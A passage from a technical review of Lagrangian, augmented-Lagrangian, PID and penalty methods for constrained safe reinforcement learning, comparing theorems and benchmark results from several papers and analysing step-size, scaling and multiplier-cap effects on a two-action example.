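For equality constraints, with one policy step per multiplier step and ω = c, the optimistic update produces exactly the same sequence of policies as the augmented Lagrangian, provided that λ starts at the augmented Lagrangian's initial multiplier plus (c − η_λ)g_0. The proof compares the weight that each method puts on ∇g. In the augmented Lagrangian, this weight is μ_t + cg_t. At each step, μ changes by η_λ g_t and the penalty part changes by c(g_t − g_{t−1}), which together give the optimistic update. Since the gradients are the same at every step, the result also holds when an optimiser such as Adam processes them.

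For equality constraints, combining a penalty c with an optimism coefficient ω acts like a penalty of c + ω. Practitioners can also set the proportional gain using methods for scheduling c, such as increasing c when violations stop shrinking.

The two methods produce different iterates for inequality constraints because optimistic ascent clips λ at zero once, while the augmented Lagrangian clips it in both the policy update and the multiplier update. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the methods still have the same fixed points. They also converge to the same solutions when started close enough to them, provided that each constraint either binds with a positive multiplier or is slack with a multiplier of zero.

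The two methods can differ in speed. With η_λ = 0.04 and c = 1.6, the multiplier of a non-binding constraint shrinks by only 2.5% at each update of the augmented Lagrangian, while optimistic ascent brings it to zero in a few steps. The theorem is also only local and assumes that the solution is strictly better than all its neighbours. Neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption because many parameter settings give the same policy.

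The equivalence breaks when the policy takes several steps for each multiplier step, because the steps after the first ascend the ordinary Lagrangian with λ fixed. PPO does this when it makes several passes over a batch, so the theorem does not cover the PPO experiments of Stooke and colleagues. An explicit augmented Lagrangian can recompute λ̃ from an estimate of the new cost during each pass.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also exclude optimisers that use the curvature of the Lagrangian, since the penalty changes that curvature. TRPO should be less affected because it uses the curvature of the KL divergence, which is the same for both methods.

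### A convergence theorem for the final policy

When the policy takes many steps per multiplier update, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. Lu and colleagues analyse this version for CMDPs. Each round t of their algorithm has two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy until L_c is within ε_t of its maximum, where ε_t shrinks in proportion to 1/t².
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← λ + (c/2) max(J_C − d, −λ/c).

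After T rounds the algorithm returns the last policy, so nobody has to store earlier policies or pick one of them at random.

In Step 1, the policy has to maximise the reward r − λ̃c(s, a), but λ̃ depends on the policy's own expected cost, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. Standard reinforcement learning proofs assume a fixed reward. Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of the action values Q(s, ·) to the action probabilities in each state and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Its error still falls in proportion to 1/K after K updates.

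The rest of the proof uses the linear programme in visit frequencies, where J_R is linear and the penalty is concave, so every local maximum of L_c is global. By the slack-variable argument, L_c is the augmented Lagrangian of a linear programme with equality constraints. A known result for such problems then bounds both the reward gap and the constraint violation of the last policy after T rounds by a constant divided by √T. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Round t takes on the order of t² policy updates to reach its tolerance, so all T rounds together take on the order of T³ updates, or 1/ε⁶.

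Halving the error takes four times as many rounds and 64 times as many gradient evaluations. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a starting probability of at least ρ_min for every state. Its constant contains a factor of 1/ρ_min². With 1,000 states, ρ_min is at most 0.001, so that factor is at least a million.

Lu and colleagues extend the theorem to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a fixed set of features. The rate is the same, but the features have to represent the required updates almost perfectly. The proof requires an error on the order of ε¹⁶, although the corollary prints this as 1/ε¹⁶. For ε = 0.1, the error must be about 10⁻¹⁶, so the result guarantees little for features that are good but not nearly exact.

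On a small grid world with exact tables, their method approached the optimum without noticeable oscillation. On a version with 60 features, PPO-Lagrangian did about as well, despite having no guarantee.

### Deep learning results

For neural networks, Lu and colleagues replaced projected Q-ascent with PPO or with SPMA, a newer policy-gradient algorithm. They trained on three speed-limited robots from Safety-Gymnasium for 10 million steps, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final policy's return, then its average cost relative to the limit.

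| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPMA with augmented Lagrangian | 3,202, −2.7 | 2,933, −0.7 | 1,687, −6.1 |
| PPO with augmented Lagrangian | 3,043, +2.4 | 2,934, −7.1 | 1,644, −9.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224, −5.0 | 3,010, −7.7 | 1,675, −6.6 |
| CPO | 3,011, −11.3 | 2,686, +6.2 | 1,683, +3.9 |

The results support Lu and colleagues' claim that the method is comparable to strong baselines, but not that it is better. In the fairest comparison, between the two PPO versions, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2% to 6% more on all three robots and met the limit every time. Lu and colleagues say that SPMA with the augmented Lagrangian satisfied the constraint most consistently. Their figures support this only on Hopper, where its worst recorded cost was 2.7 below the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's was 7.7 above. On Ant, SPMA's worst cost was 7.2 above the limit and PPO-Lagrangian's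 was 2.3 below.

The baselines had some disadvantages. Lu and colleagues removed their division by 1 + λ, which they consider a heuristic without theoretical support, and did not tune CPO's settings as they did the others'.

In an ablation, varying the number of policy iterations per multiplier update from 1 to 20 had little effect on the final policy. Solving step 1 accurately therefore seems unimportant on these tasks, although it accounts for most of the theoretical complexity.

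### One weight for two updates

In the theorem, c sets both the penalty and the multiplier step, which is c/2. In the classical method, the penalty and the multiplier step are equal. Using one parameter for both is harmless when the policy fully maximises L_c in each round, as in the two-action example above, but not when the policy takes a single step.

In the two-action problem with η_λ = c and η_p = 1, small deviations from the solution oscillate for every c below 16. At c = 1, the oscillation has a period of 25 updates, and its amplitude falls to 45% of its previous value each cycle. Raising the shared weight increases the damping but also strengthens the restoring force that drives the oscillation. Setting the two separately, with c = 1.6 and η_λ = 0.04, removes the oscillation.

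Using the same value for c and η_λ also speeds up the integral windup described in the previous section. With the same cost of 100 and limit of 25, and c = η_λ = 0.1, λ reaches 37.5 after 5 batches instead of 50 batches, and the quadratic term adds 7.5 to the weight on cost. In their deep learning runs, Lu and colleagues tuned η_λ separately from c.

### APPO and CSPO

APPO (Dai et al., 2023) adds a quadratic penalty to PPO-Lagrangian to damp cost oscillations. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) criticizes APPO and similar methods for using one penalty weight everywhere. The same weight can be too strong where the cost responds sharply to the policy's parameters and too weak where it responds little.

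Their remedy starts from the smallest parameter change that would bring a linear approximation of the cost back to the limit:

Δθ = −g∇g/|∇g|²

CSPO aims for a fraction α of this change, between 0 and 1. It does so by adding the penalty (α/2) max(0, g)²/|∇g|² to the objective, which gives the effective multiplier

λ + α max(0, g)/|∇g|²

The multiplier has its own step size and the usual update, so CSPO does not use one weight for both.

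In the previous section's equation for the violation, a proportional gain K_P produces friction K_P|∇g|². CSPO's gain of α/|∇g|² makes this friction equal to α, however steep the cost is. The friction acts only above the limit, so the half of each cycle spent below it has no damping. The one-sided penalty also breaks only part of the tie in the two-action problem. At λ = 1, every p up to 0.5 still gives the same value, whereas the augmented Lagrangian has a single peak.

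Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra penalty does not change the points that satisfy the first-order conditions of the constrained problem, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero within the limit. The result does not imply that training converges to such a point.

They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the return and cost of four methods on eight of the tasks, averaged over the last 100 epochs after dropping the best and worst quarters of the results.

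| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 | 2,961, 24.5 | 3,232, 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 | 6,093, 25.3 | 6,497, 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 | 1,771, 23.1 | 2,008, 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,230, 23.6 | 1,692, 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 64, 30.5 | 67, 24.7 | 75, 2.6 | 91, 4.8 |
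| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.0, 25.0 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 | 9.0, 25.2 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.1, 24.3 | 23.8, 23.7 |

APPO's quadratic term brought the cost closer to the limit. APPO's average cost was within 2 of the limit on seven of the eight tasks, compared with five for PPO-Lagrangian. But its reward was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on five tasks.

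Four methods, including CSPO, met the cost limit on all eight tasks, and CSPO had the highest return of the four on every task except HalfCheetah. There, the PID version's return was 39% higher and still within the limit. FOCOPS, a first-order method without a quadratic penalty, had a return of 2,871 on HalfCheetah at a cost of 20.3. Many of CSPO's leads are within the variation between seeds, and its confidence interval overlaps APPO's on every task except Ant, Humanoid and Hopper.

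The PID results also show the limits of these comparisons. A proportional gain and a quadratic penalty are closely related in theory, but on PointGoal the PID version scored 6.4 and APPO scored 23.1. Unsuitable gains, the derivative term or the several passes per batch could each explain the difference.

Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's improvement over APPO and PPO-Lagrangian to scaling by |∇g|, but the comparison does not fully isolate this effect because they also chose α by task type, at 0.85 for moving robots and 0.3 for navigation. Running CSPO without the scaling and with α retuned would be a cleaner test. They also propose a version without task-specific tuning, which sets α to the relative violation max(0, J_C − d)/d, capped at 1.

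Belouadah and colleagues also compared recovery from violations in regions where the cost was flat (|∇g| in the lowest 30%) and steep (|∇g| in the highest 30%). On Ant, CSPO took an average of 3.6 epochs to return to the limit from flat regions and 5.3 from steep ones. On Humanoid, it took 2.3 and 6.2. They see the slower recovery as useful caution in steep regions, but the derivation does not predict it, because the scaling is meant to remove the same fraction of the violation everywhere. Violations may be larger in steep regions, or the clipping and smoothing that CSPO applies to the scaling factor may weaken the correction there.

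### Exact penalties and P3O

A penalty proportional to the violation, instead of to its square, can give the right answer without any multiplier. The objective is

J_R − κ max(0, g)

If κ > λ*, the maximisers of J_R − κ max(0, g) are the optimal constrained policies. For any policy, replacing κ with λ* and then max(0, g) with g cannot lower this objective, and the result is the ordinary Lagrangian at λ*, which is at most J_R(π*). A policy whose penalised objective equals J_R(π*) must have g ≤ 0, since otherwise the first replacement would raise the value above this bound. This is called an exact penalty because a finite weight is enough.

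In the two-action problem, λ* = 1. With κ = 0.5, the reward still outweighs the penalty above the limit, so the best policy is p = 1. With κ = 2, the best policy is p = 0.5.

P3O, a PPO variant from 2022, uses a penalty of this kind. It has no multiplier, so it avoids the lag between cost and λ. However, nobody knows λ* before training, and too large a κ is also harmful, because the weight on cost jumps from 0 to κ at the limit. In the two-action problem with κ = 20 and η_p = 1, a single gradient step takes a policy just above the limit from p = 0.5 to p = 0.009, and the policy then needs about 125 updates to get back. At κ = 2, the same step only takes p to 0.44. PPO's clipping would limit the size of the step but not the gradient noise, which κ multiplies too. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the large coefficients P3O needs can amplify errors in the gradient estimates.

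In the comparison on Hopper, P3O had a return of 1,255 and a cost of 24.4. Its return was about the same as APPO's and twice PPO-Lagrangian's, but lower than those of CSPO and the PID version.

### Off-policy training and diffusion policies

Algorithms that reuse stored data depend on a cost critic, and a quadratic penalty cannot correct a critic that is wrong. If the cost limit is 25 and the critic estimates a cost of 25 when the true cost is 30, the violation appears to be zero, and the penalty only steadies the policy at a cost above the limit.

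The conservative augmented Lagrangian of Wu and colleagues (2024) trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation as the cost estimate. If the critics average 20 with a standard deviation of 6, adding one standard deviation gives 26, which counts as a violation of a limit of 25. Wu and colleagues report final performance comparable to on-policy methods from far fewer samples, with fewer violations during training. The higher cost estimate can also reduce reward while the critics' estimates still differ.

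Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the augmented Lagrangian to a diffusion policy. Such a policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. It can represent several separate good actions in the same state, which the usual bell-shaped distribution cannot. The policy aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is a temperature and E is an energy built from the critics:

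E = −Q_R + λ(Q_C − d)

The gradient of the energy E guides each step of noise removal. Cheng and colleagues found that noisy critics and a changing λ make E irregular and the guidance unstable. They therefore replace the penalty with the augmented form, [max(0, λ + c(Q_C − d))² − λ²]/(2c), which adds the curvature c∇Q_C∇Q_Cᵀ near the limit. In their plots for a simulated wheeled robot after 100 training episodes, the energy surface is smoother with the augmented form. They also claim competitive returns with consistently fewer violations than earlier methods.

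However, Cheng and colleagues go too far when they claim, in their theorem, that the augmented form leaves the policy's distribution unchanged at λ*. Where the penalty is active, the two energies differ by (c/2)(Q_C − d)², which is zero only for actions whose cost is exactly d. With c = T = 1, the penalty makes an action whose expected cost is 2 above the limit e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely relative to an action at the limit. The earlier argument for an unchanged optimum applies when the penalty acts on the policy's average cost. Cheng and colleagues apply the penalty to every state and action separately, so it also penalises variation in cost around the limit, even when the average is acceptable. This may be desirable for safety, but the resulting problem differs from the CMDP.

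## Sensitivity to step sizes, cost limits and reward scale: a study of 2,480 runs

The comparisons so far mostly used one cost limit, one reward scale and one set of step sizes per method. A method that wins under those settings may lose under others. In the two-action problem, changing the ratio η_λ/η_p alone moved the peak cost from 0.72 to 0.99. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied how much the multiplier matters in deep reinforcement learning. They extended and retitled the paper in March 2026.

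The revised study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot navigates among obstacles (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1), and in the other four, a walking or running robot has a speed limit (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). Every run lasts 35 million steps. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each multiplier, which makes 2,000 runs. The other 480 runs compare the standard update, a PID update and a multiplier fixed at λ*, at two cost limits per task. One limit is the customary 25, and the other is 10 for navigation and 400 for the speed-limited robots.

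### Return-cost frontiers

The best return v(d) under each cost limit d forms a curve, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. A policy trained with a fixed λ maximises J_R − λJ_C, so it should land where a line of slope λ touches this curve from above. Sweeping λ from large to small therefore traces the curve from low-cost, low-return policies to high-cost, high-return ones. Plotting the return and cost of each trained policy gives an empirical version of the curve, which Spoor and colleagues call a Pareto frontier.

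The slope of the frontier at a limit is the reward lost per unit of tightening, so it measures how much the limit restricts the agent. If the slope is close to zero, the agent gives up almost no reward to comply, and nearly any algorithm will look good. A fixed limit of 25 can therefore be a hard test on one task and an easy one on another. For a speed-limited robot, a limit of 25 allows speeding in 2.5% of an episode's 1,000 steps, whereas 400 allows it in 40%. Training at two limits samples two parts of each frontier, which gives a fairer comparison than training at a single customary limit.

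The first version of the study found that return rose almost in a straight line with cost on the four navigation tasks. A straight frontier makes a fixed multiplier hard to set, because a small change in λ can move the best policy from one end of the frontier to the other. In the two-action problem, where v(d) = d for every limit up to 1, this happens as λ passes 1. The first version's sweeps fit this pattern, since only multipliers close to λ* gave high returns within the limit. Spoor and colleagues could not tell whether the frontiers were straight because of how these tasks define reward and cost.

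An empirical frontier also depends on the algorithm that produced it. In a small test on Circle1, SAC trained with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds produced a frontier with a different shape from PPO's and a worse trade-off between return and cost. The true curve v(d) depends only on the task, so at least one of the two algorithms fell short of it. A measured slope is therefore affected by whatever the optimiser failed to learn, and the study's evidence is mostly about PPO.

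### Learned multipliers against fixed ones

In the first version, Spoor and colleagues trained the sweep runs for 10 million steps and compared the standard update with a multiplier fixed at λ*, the value at which the sweep's cost curve crossed the limit. The two reached the same return on Circle1 and Goal1, and the learned multiplier did better on Button1 and Push1. They concluded that learning λ can beat the best fixed value because a multiplier that starts near zero lets the agent learn to earn reward first and then correct its cost, while using λ* from the start makes it learn more cautiously and slowly.

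That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. Push1 had not converged by the end of training, so a faster learner would look better there even if its final policy were no better. λ* also came from a grid, and on a nearly straight frontier a small error in λ* can change the policy a lot. The experiment still shows something useful, that a learned multiplier can match a laborious sweep in a single run.

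### Gradient ascent against one PI setting

The first version also compared update rules at a cost limit of 25, with six seeds. The table gives each rule's best return within the limit and the share of training steps over the limit after the cost first reached it. On Goal1, the cost never reached the limit with the PI update.

| Task | Return, standard | Return, PI | Steps over the limit, standard | Steps over the limit, PI |
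|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | none | 47.3% | none |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PI update had a smoother multiplier than the standard update and performed better on Circle1 and Push1, while the standard update performed better on Goal1 and Button1. The revised study, which covered twice as many tasks and two cost limits, likewise found that no update rule was best in every setting.

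This is weak evidence against PID control, because both versions of the study tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 10⁻⁴ and K_D = 0. With equal gains the rule becomes

λ = 10⁻⁴ (I + Δ)

where I is the running total of violations and Δ the current one. Since I already includes the current violation, the proportional term just counts it a second time. In the two-action problem with K_I = 10⁻⁴, removing the oscillation takes K_P = 0.08, which is 800 times larger. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments and 0.1 in a test of reward scaling. They also multiplied costs by 1/10, but even if that factor entered both the penalty and the controller, the smallest of these gains corresponds to 0.001 for unscaled costs, ten times the value that Spoor and colleagues used.

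The tested rule is therefore close to a very slow standard update, and λ may change smoothly because each update is so small. A violation of 30 increases the running total's contribution to λ by 0.003 per iteration. At one iteration per 20,000 steps, λ would take about 20 million steps to rise by 3. The first version started λ at 0.001, which probably explains why the PI update never met the limit on Goal1.

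### Scaling rules in the two-action problem

Any gain or step size has a meaning only relative to the units of reward and cost. Suppose that a designer multiplies the rewards of the two-action problem by ρ, and the costs and the limit by κ. The best policy is still p = 0.5, but the equations of motion become

dθ/dt = η_p (ρ − κλ) p(1 − p)

dλ/dt = η_λ κ (p − 0.5)

The two actions now tie at λ* = ρ/κ. Measuring the multiplier as a fraction of its target, ℓ = λ/λ*, gives

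dθ/dt = ρη_p (1 − ℓ) p(1 − p)

dℓ/dt = (κ²/ρ) η_λ (p − 0.5)

These are the original equations with new step sizes, ρη_p for the policy and κ²η_λ/ρ for the multiplier. The ratio that sets the overshoot is

(η_λ/η_p) · κ²/ρ²

and the peak follows from cosh θ_peak = 1 + ρ²η_p/(2κ²η_λ). Tenfold rewards act like a multiplier that is 100 times slower relative to the policy, and tenfold costs act like one that is 100 times faster. The table uses η_p = 1 and η_λ = 0.04. To make the rows comparable, it gives costs in the original units, where the limit is 0.5. The excess is the sum of the violations from the start until λ reaches its highest value.

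| Change | λ* | Effective ratio | Peak cost | Updates to the peak | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.04 | 0.964 | 61 | 50 |
| Rewards × 10 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 502 | 500 |
| Rewards × 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.62 | 32 | 5 |
| Costs × 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.62 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Costs × 0.1 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 5,020 | 5,000 |

Multiplying rewards by 10 gives the same λ* and the same peak as dividing costs by 10, but the loop takes ten times as long with the smaller costs. The period of small oscillations near the solution is 8π/(κ√(η_p η_λ)), which depends on the cost scale but not the reward scale, because the reward scale affects the policy and the multiplier in opposite directions and cancels out.

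The peak of 0.62 holds for continuous motion. With tenfold costs and discrete updates, the peak is 0.63 if the multiplier is updated first and 0.68 if the policy and multiplier are updated simultaneously. With simultaneous updates, small oscillations also grow by about 12% per update, so a multiplier this fast removes most of the overshoot but makes the system unstable.

### What Adam changes

PPO implementations normally train the policy with Adam instead of plain gradient steps, and Adam's normalised steps remove most of the effect of gradient scale. In the two-action problem, this eliminates the factor ρ from the policy's step, so the effective ratio changes by κ²/ρ instead of κ²/ρ².

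Stooke and colleagues' results fit this rule. They argue that multiplying rewards by ρ requires doing the same to the initial λ and all three PID gains. On PointGoal1 with integral control only, learning looked the same at K_I = 0.1 with tenfold rewards, K_I = 0.01 with normal rewards, and K_I = 0.001 with rewards divided by ten. With plain policy steps, the designer would also have to divide η_p by ρ.

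Implementations differ in how they update the multiplier. SafePO uses Adam. OmniSafe's documentation gives the plain update but also lists the optimiser for λ as a setting, without naming a default. Spoor and colleagues ran OmniSafe with a step size of 0.035, the same as SafePO's. At that value, a plain update moves λ much further than Adam does after a large violation, as in the earlier example.

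Adam also changes the effect of cost scale. Multiplying all costs by κ multiplies every violation by κ, but Adam cancels this factor. Only the change in λ* remains, so the effective ratio changes by a factor of κ/ρ. Multiplying costs by ten then has the same effect as making the multiplier ten times faster, rather than 100 times faster.

The cancellation also makes λ slow to fall after large violations, because Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size changes slowly. Suppose the violation is 100 for the first 50 updates and −5 for the next 50. With a step size of 0.035, plain updates would raise λ by 175 in the first phase, while Adam raises it by only 1.75. By the end of the second phase, however, the estimate still reflects the large violations, so Adam lowers λ by only about 0.002 per update, roughly a sixteenth of what it would without that history.

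### Gradient-ratio scaling

Stooke and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no knowledge of the units. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio

β = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|

and train the policy along (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with the cost weight u = λ/(1 + λ). The two gradients then have the same length, and λ = 1 means that reward and cost have equal influence on the update, whatever their units.

They tested the ratio on PointGoal1 with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, a cost limit of 25, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001. The ratio made the three learning curves nearly identical. They differed sharply without it, and λ had not reached its final value in the run with tenfold rewards. Tests on DoggoGoal2 and with other gains gave similar results. An alternative that compares the KL divergence reward-only and cost-only updates would cause in the policy also worked, but less uniformly.

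In the two-action problem β equals ρ/κ, so λ* is always 1. The table lists the factor by which rescaling changes the effective ratio for each combination, under the approximation that Adam removes the gradient's scale completely.

| Policy optimiser | Multiplier optimiser | Gradient ratio β | Change in η_λ/η_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | No | κ²/ρ² |
| Adam | Plain | No | κ²/ρ |
| Adam | Adam | No | κ/ρ |
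| Adam | Plain | Yes | κ |
| Adam | Adam | Yes | None |

The ratio alone leaves the multiplier sensitive to the cost scale because the controller still receives the raw violation. Stooke and colleagues rescaled only rewards, so their test could not reveal this sensitivity.

The same argument predicts λ* = 1 on every task with a binding limit. At such an optimum the gradients satisfy ∇J_R = λ_true ∇J_C, where λ_true is the multiplier without gradient-ratio scaling. So β equals λ_true and the scaled multiplier must be 1. The revised study used gradient-ratio scaling in every run, so its values of λ* can be checked against this prediction.

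| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | λ* at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| PointGoal1 | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| PointButton1 | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| PointPush1 | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| HopperVelocity | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2dVelocity | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| AntVelocity | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

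At a limit of 25, the prediction holds roughly for the speed-limited robots and fails for Goal1 and Button1. Noise is a likely reason. Error in a gradient estimated from a small batch contributes to the gradient's length, so when errors dominate, β measures the ratio of the errors' lengths. The smallest value, 0.07 for Hopper, is below the range of the sweep, so it must be an extrapolation. At a limit of 400, the constraint hardly affects Hopper.

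On PointGoal1, λ* doubled when the limit fell from 25 to 10, and on AntVelocity it halved when the limit rose from 25 to 400. On all eight tasks, λ* moved in the direction that a concave frontier implies. The weight on cost is λβ, and β varies across tasks and during training, so the λ* values are not slopes of the frontier. These values also do not carry over to code that lacks the ratio.

The first version left open whether reward scaling would make λ* more consistent across tasks. The revised study uses the ratio in every run, and λ* still varies sixfold across tasks at a cost limit of 25 and more than a hundredfold at the other limits. Because the revised study has no runs without scaling, it cannot show how sensitive ordinary PPO-Lagrangian is to the scale of its rewards.

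The ratio has another weakness when violations are rare. If the cost gradient is nearly zero because the policy is already safe, β scales it up to the length of the reward gradient, so noise in the cost estimate affects the policy as much as a real signal would.

### Policy step sizes that shrink as λ grows

A larger multiplier also changes which policy step size works best. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu et al., 2024) shows this on a task in which a simulated car must drive fast within safety limits. PPO did better with a learning rate of 0.0006 than with 0.0003 when λ was fixed at 1, but worse when λ was fixed at 5.

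The usual theory of gradient descent gives a reason. If the reward gradient changes by at most L_R per unit of movement in the parameters, and the cost gradient by at most L_C, the gradient of the Lagrangian changes by at most L(λ) = L_R + λL_C. A safe step is inversely proportional to this number. Chen and colleagues derive two rules, η_p = 1/(2L(λ)) and η_p = μ/(2L(λ)²), where μ is a lower bound on the curvature. The constants are expensive to estimate, so in practice they use

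η_p = H_1/(λ + H_2) or η_p = H_1/(λ + H_2)²

with H_1 = 0.001 and H_2 = 3 for the linear rule, and 0.015 and 6 for the quadratic one. As λ goes from 1 to 5, the linear rule halves the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.000125, the same proportion as in their example. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, looks similar, but Adam largely undoes that division. Changing the learning rate itself has a lasting effect.

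The derivation is weaker than the idea. It assumes that the negative of the Lagrangian, which Chen and colleagues minimise, curves upward by at least μ in every direction. They concede that this is generally false in reinforcement learning, and in the two-action problem the curvature is exactly zero at the solution. The bound behind the linear rule is also too loose to show progress, because it allows the distance to the best policy to grow by a factor of at least 1.37 in one step. The bound behind the quadratic rule does guarantee that the distance shrinks.

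Chen and colleagues combined these rules with PID control of λ and tested them on four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite of simulated balls and cars. They used a cost limit of 10, five seeds, and the same H_1 and H_2 on every task. Both rules beat four constant learning rates on two tasks and matched the best of them on the other two. They then scaled each method's learning rate by eight factors between 0.2 and 4 on the car task.

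| Method | Mean return over eight settings | Lowest return | Settings with mean cost below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 514 | 421 | 5 |
| Linear rule | 529 | 502 | 4 |
| Quadratic rule | 531 | 510 | 5 |

The adaptive rules protect mainly against a learning rate that is far too small. When the smallest learning rate is excluded, the three averages are 527, 533 and 534. The rules did not improve constraint satisfaction. The linear rule's average cost over all settings was 10.99, above the limit.

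### Metagradients

An algorithm can also adjust settings such as step sizes during training. A metagradient algorithm takes a normal training step, measures how well the updated policy performs, and differentiates that result through the training step with respect to the setting.

The two-action problem shows how this could tune η_λ. The multiplier moves to λ + η_λ(p − 0.5), and the policy then takes a step with the new multiplier. A larger η_λ makes the new p lower if the old cost was above the limit, and higher if it was below. If the aim is to reduce the next squared violation, the metagradient raises η_λ when two successive policies lie on the same side of the limit and lowers it when the cost has just crossed. The cost crosses the limit only twice per loop, so η_λ would rise at nearly every update. This would reduce the overshoot but add no damping, which is a risk of looking only one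 step ahead.

According to *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024), Calian and colleagues used metagradients to tune the learning rate of the multiplier λ in 2020. *Meta SAC-Lag* tunes two other settings of SAC-Lagrangian, the size of the entropy bonus and the cost limit. Each round updates λ, the policy, the limit and the bonus, in that order.

When the cost limit is learned, the algorithm moves it to increase an objective equal to the penalised cost minus the reward of the updated policy. In the two-action problem, the derivatives of this objective make the limit rise when λ is above 1 and fall when λ is below 1. At λ = 1, any policy whose cost equals the current limit is a resting point, so nothing brings the cost back to the 0.5 that the designer asked for. This may be acceptable if the original limit was arbitrary, but not if it is a safety requirement.

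Honari and colleagues compared the method with SAC-Lagrangian, whose limit and initial multiplier they had tuned by hand. Episodes ended at the first violation. The table gives the return, then the fraction of episodes with a violation.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian, tuned | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956, 0.42 | 813, 0.49 |
| Robot closing a drawer | 2.2, 0.69 | 63.1, 0.20 |
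| Car driving in a circle | 11.7, 0.10 | 13.8, 0.31 |
| Arm moving a box without toppling it | −6.6, 0.66 | 7.5, 0.004 |
| Hand turning an egg | 129, 0.21 | 115, 0.11 |

Meta SAC-Lag did better on both return and safety in two tasks, worse on both in one, and better on only one of the two measures in the other two tasks. It was also trained on a real robot arm to pour coffee without spilling. The method still needed some tuning by hand, because it started from the multipliers chosen for SAC-Lagrangian on each task, which ranged from 10 to 1,000.

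### Initial values, caps and slow multipliers

The initial multiplier λ_0 matters as much as the step size in the early part of training. In the two-action problem, starting at p = 0.5 with λ_0 between 0 and 1, the peak follows from

cosh θ_peak = 1 + η_p(1 − λ_0)²/(2η_λ)

At η_λ = 0.04, the peak cost is 0.96 for λ_0 = 0, 0.89 for λ_0 = 0.5 and 0.5 for λ_0 = 1, where no overshoot occurs. The overshoot returns when λ_0 is too high. From λ_0 = 2, the policy first loses almost all its reward, with p falling to 0.04, and the cost then peaks at 0.96, 122 updates later than from λ_0 = 0.

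Stooke and colleagues note that gradient-ratio scaling makes λ_0 = 1 a natural choice, although they kept λ_0 = 0 in their own runs. Spoor and colleagues changed λ_0 from 0.001 in the first version of their paper to 1 in the revision. A low initial value is attractive in simulation, where the agent can learn the task before the penalty grows, but much less so on a real machine, where every early violation has real consequences.

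Chen and colleagues prove a bound that connects the initial value to the step size. After K updates, the best multiplier so far has a dual value within

(λ_0 − λ*)²/(2η_λK) + η_λG²/2 + average policy error

of the optimum, where G is the largest possible violation. The initial error shrinks faster with a large η_λ, while the second term grows with it. The sum of the two is smallest at η_λ = |λ_0 − λ*|/(G√K). Multiplying rewards by ρ multiplies this value by ρ, and multiplying costs by κ divides it by κ², which agrees with the rule for Adam on the policy and plain steps on λ. The bound is too loose to pick an actual number.

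Many implementations also cap λ. A cap below λ* makes the method fail, because in the two-action problem a multiplier that cannot exceed 1 never pushes the cost down. A cap slightly above λ* slows the recovery but also damps the oscillation. With λ_0 = 0, η_λ = 0.04 and a cap of 1.2, the cost takes about 160 updates to return to the limit once λ reaches the cap, compared with about 50 without it, but later peaks reach only 0.72 instead of 0.96. λ* is not known in advance, so the Slater bound from the opening section is a safer basis for a cap. The cap also has to change with the units of reward and cost, as λ* does. Spoor and colleagues capped λ at 100, which was too high to affect any of their values of λ*.

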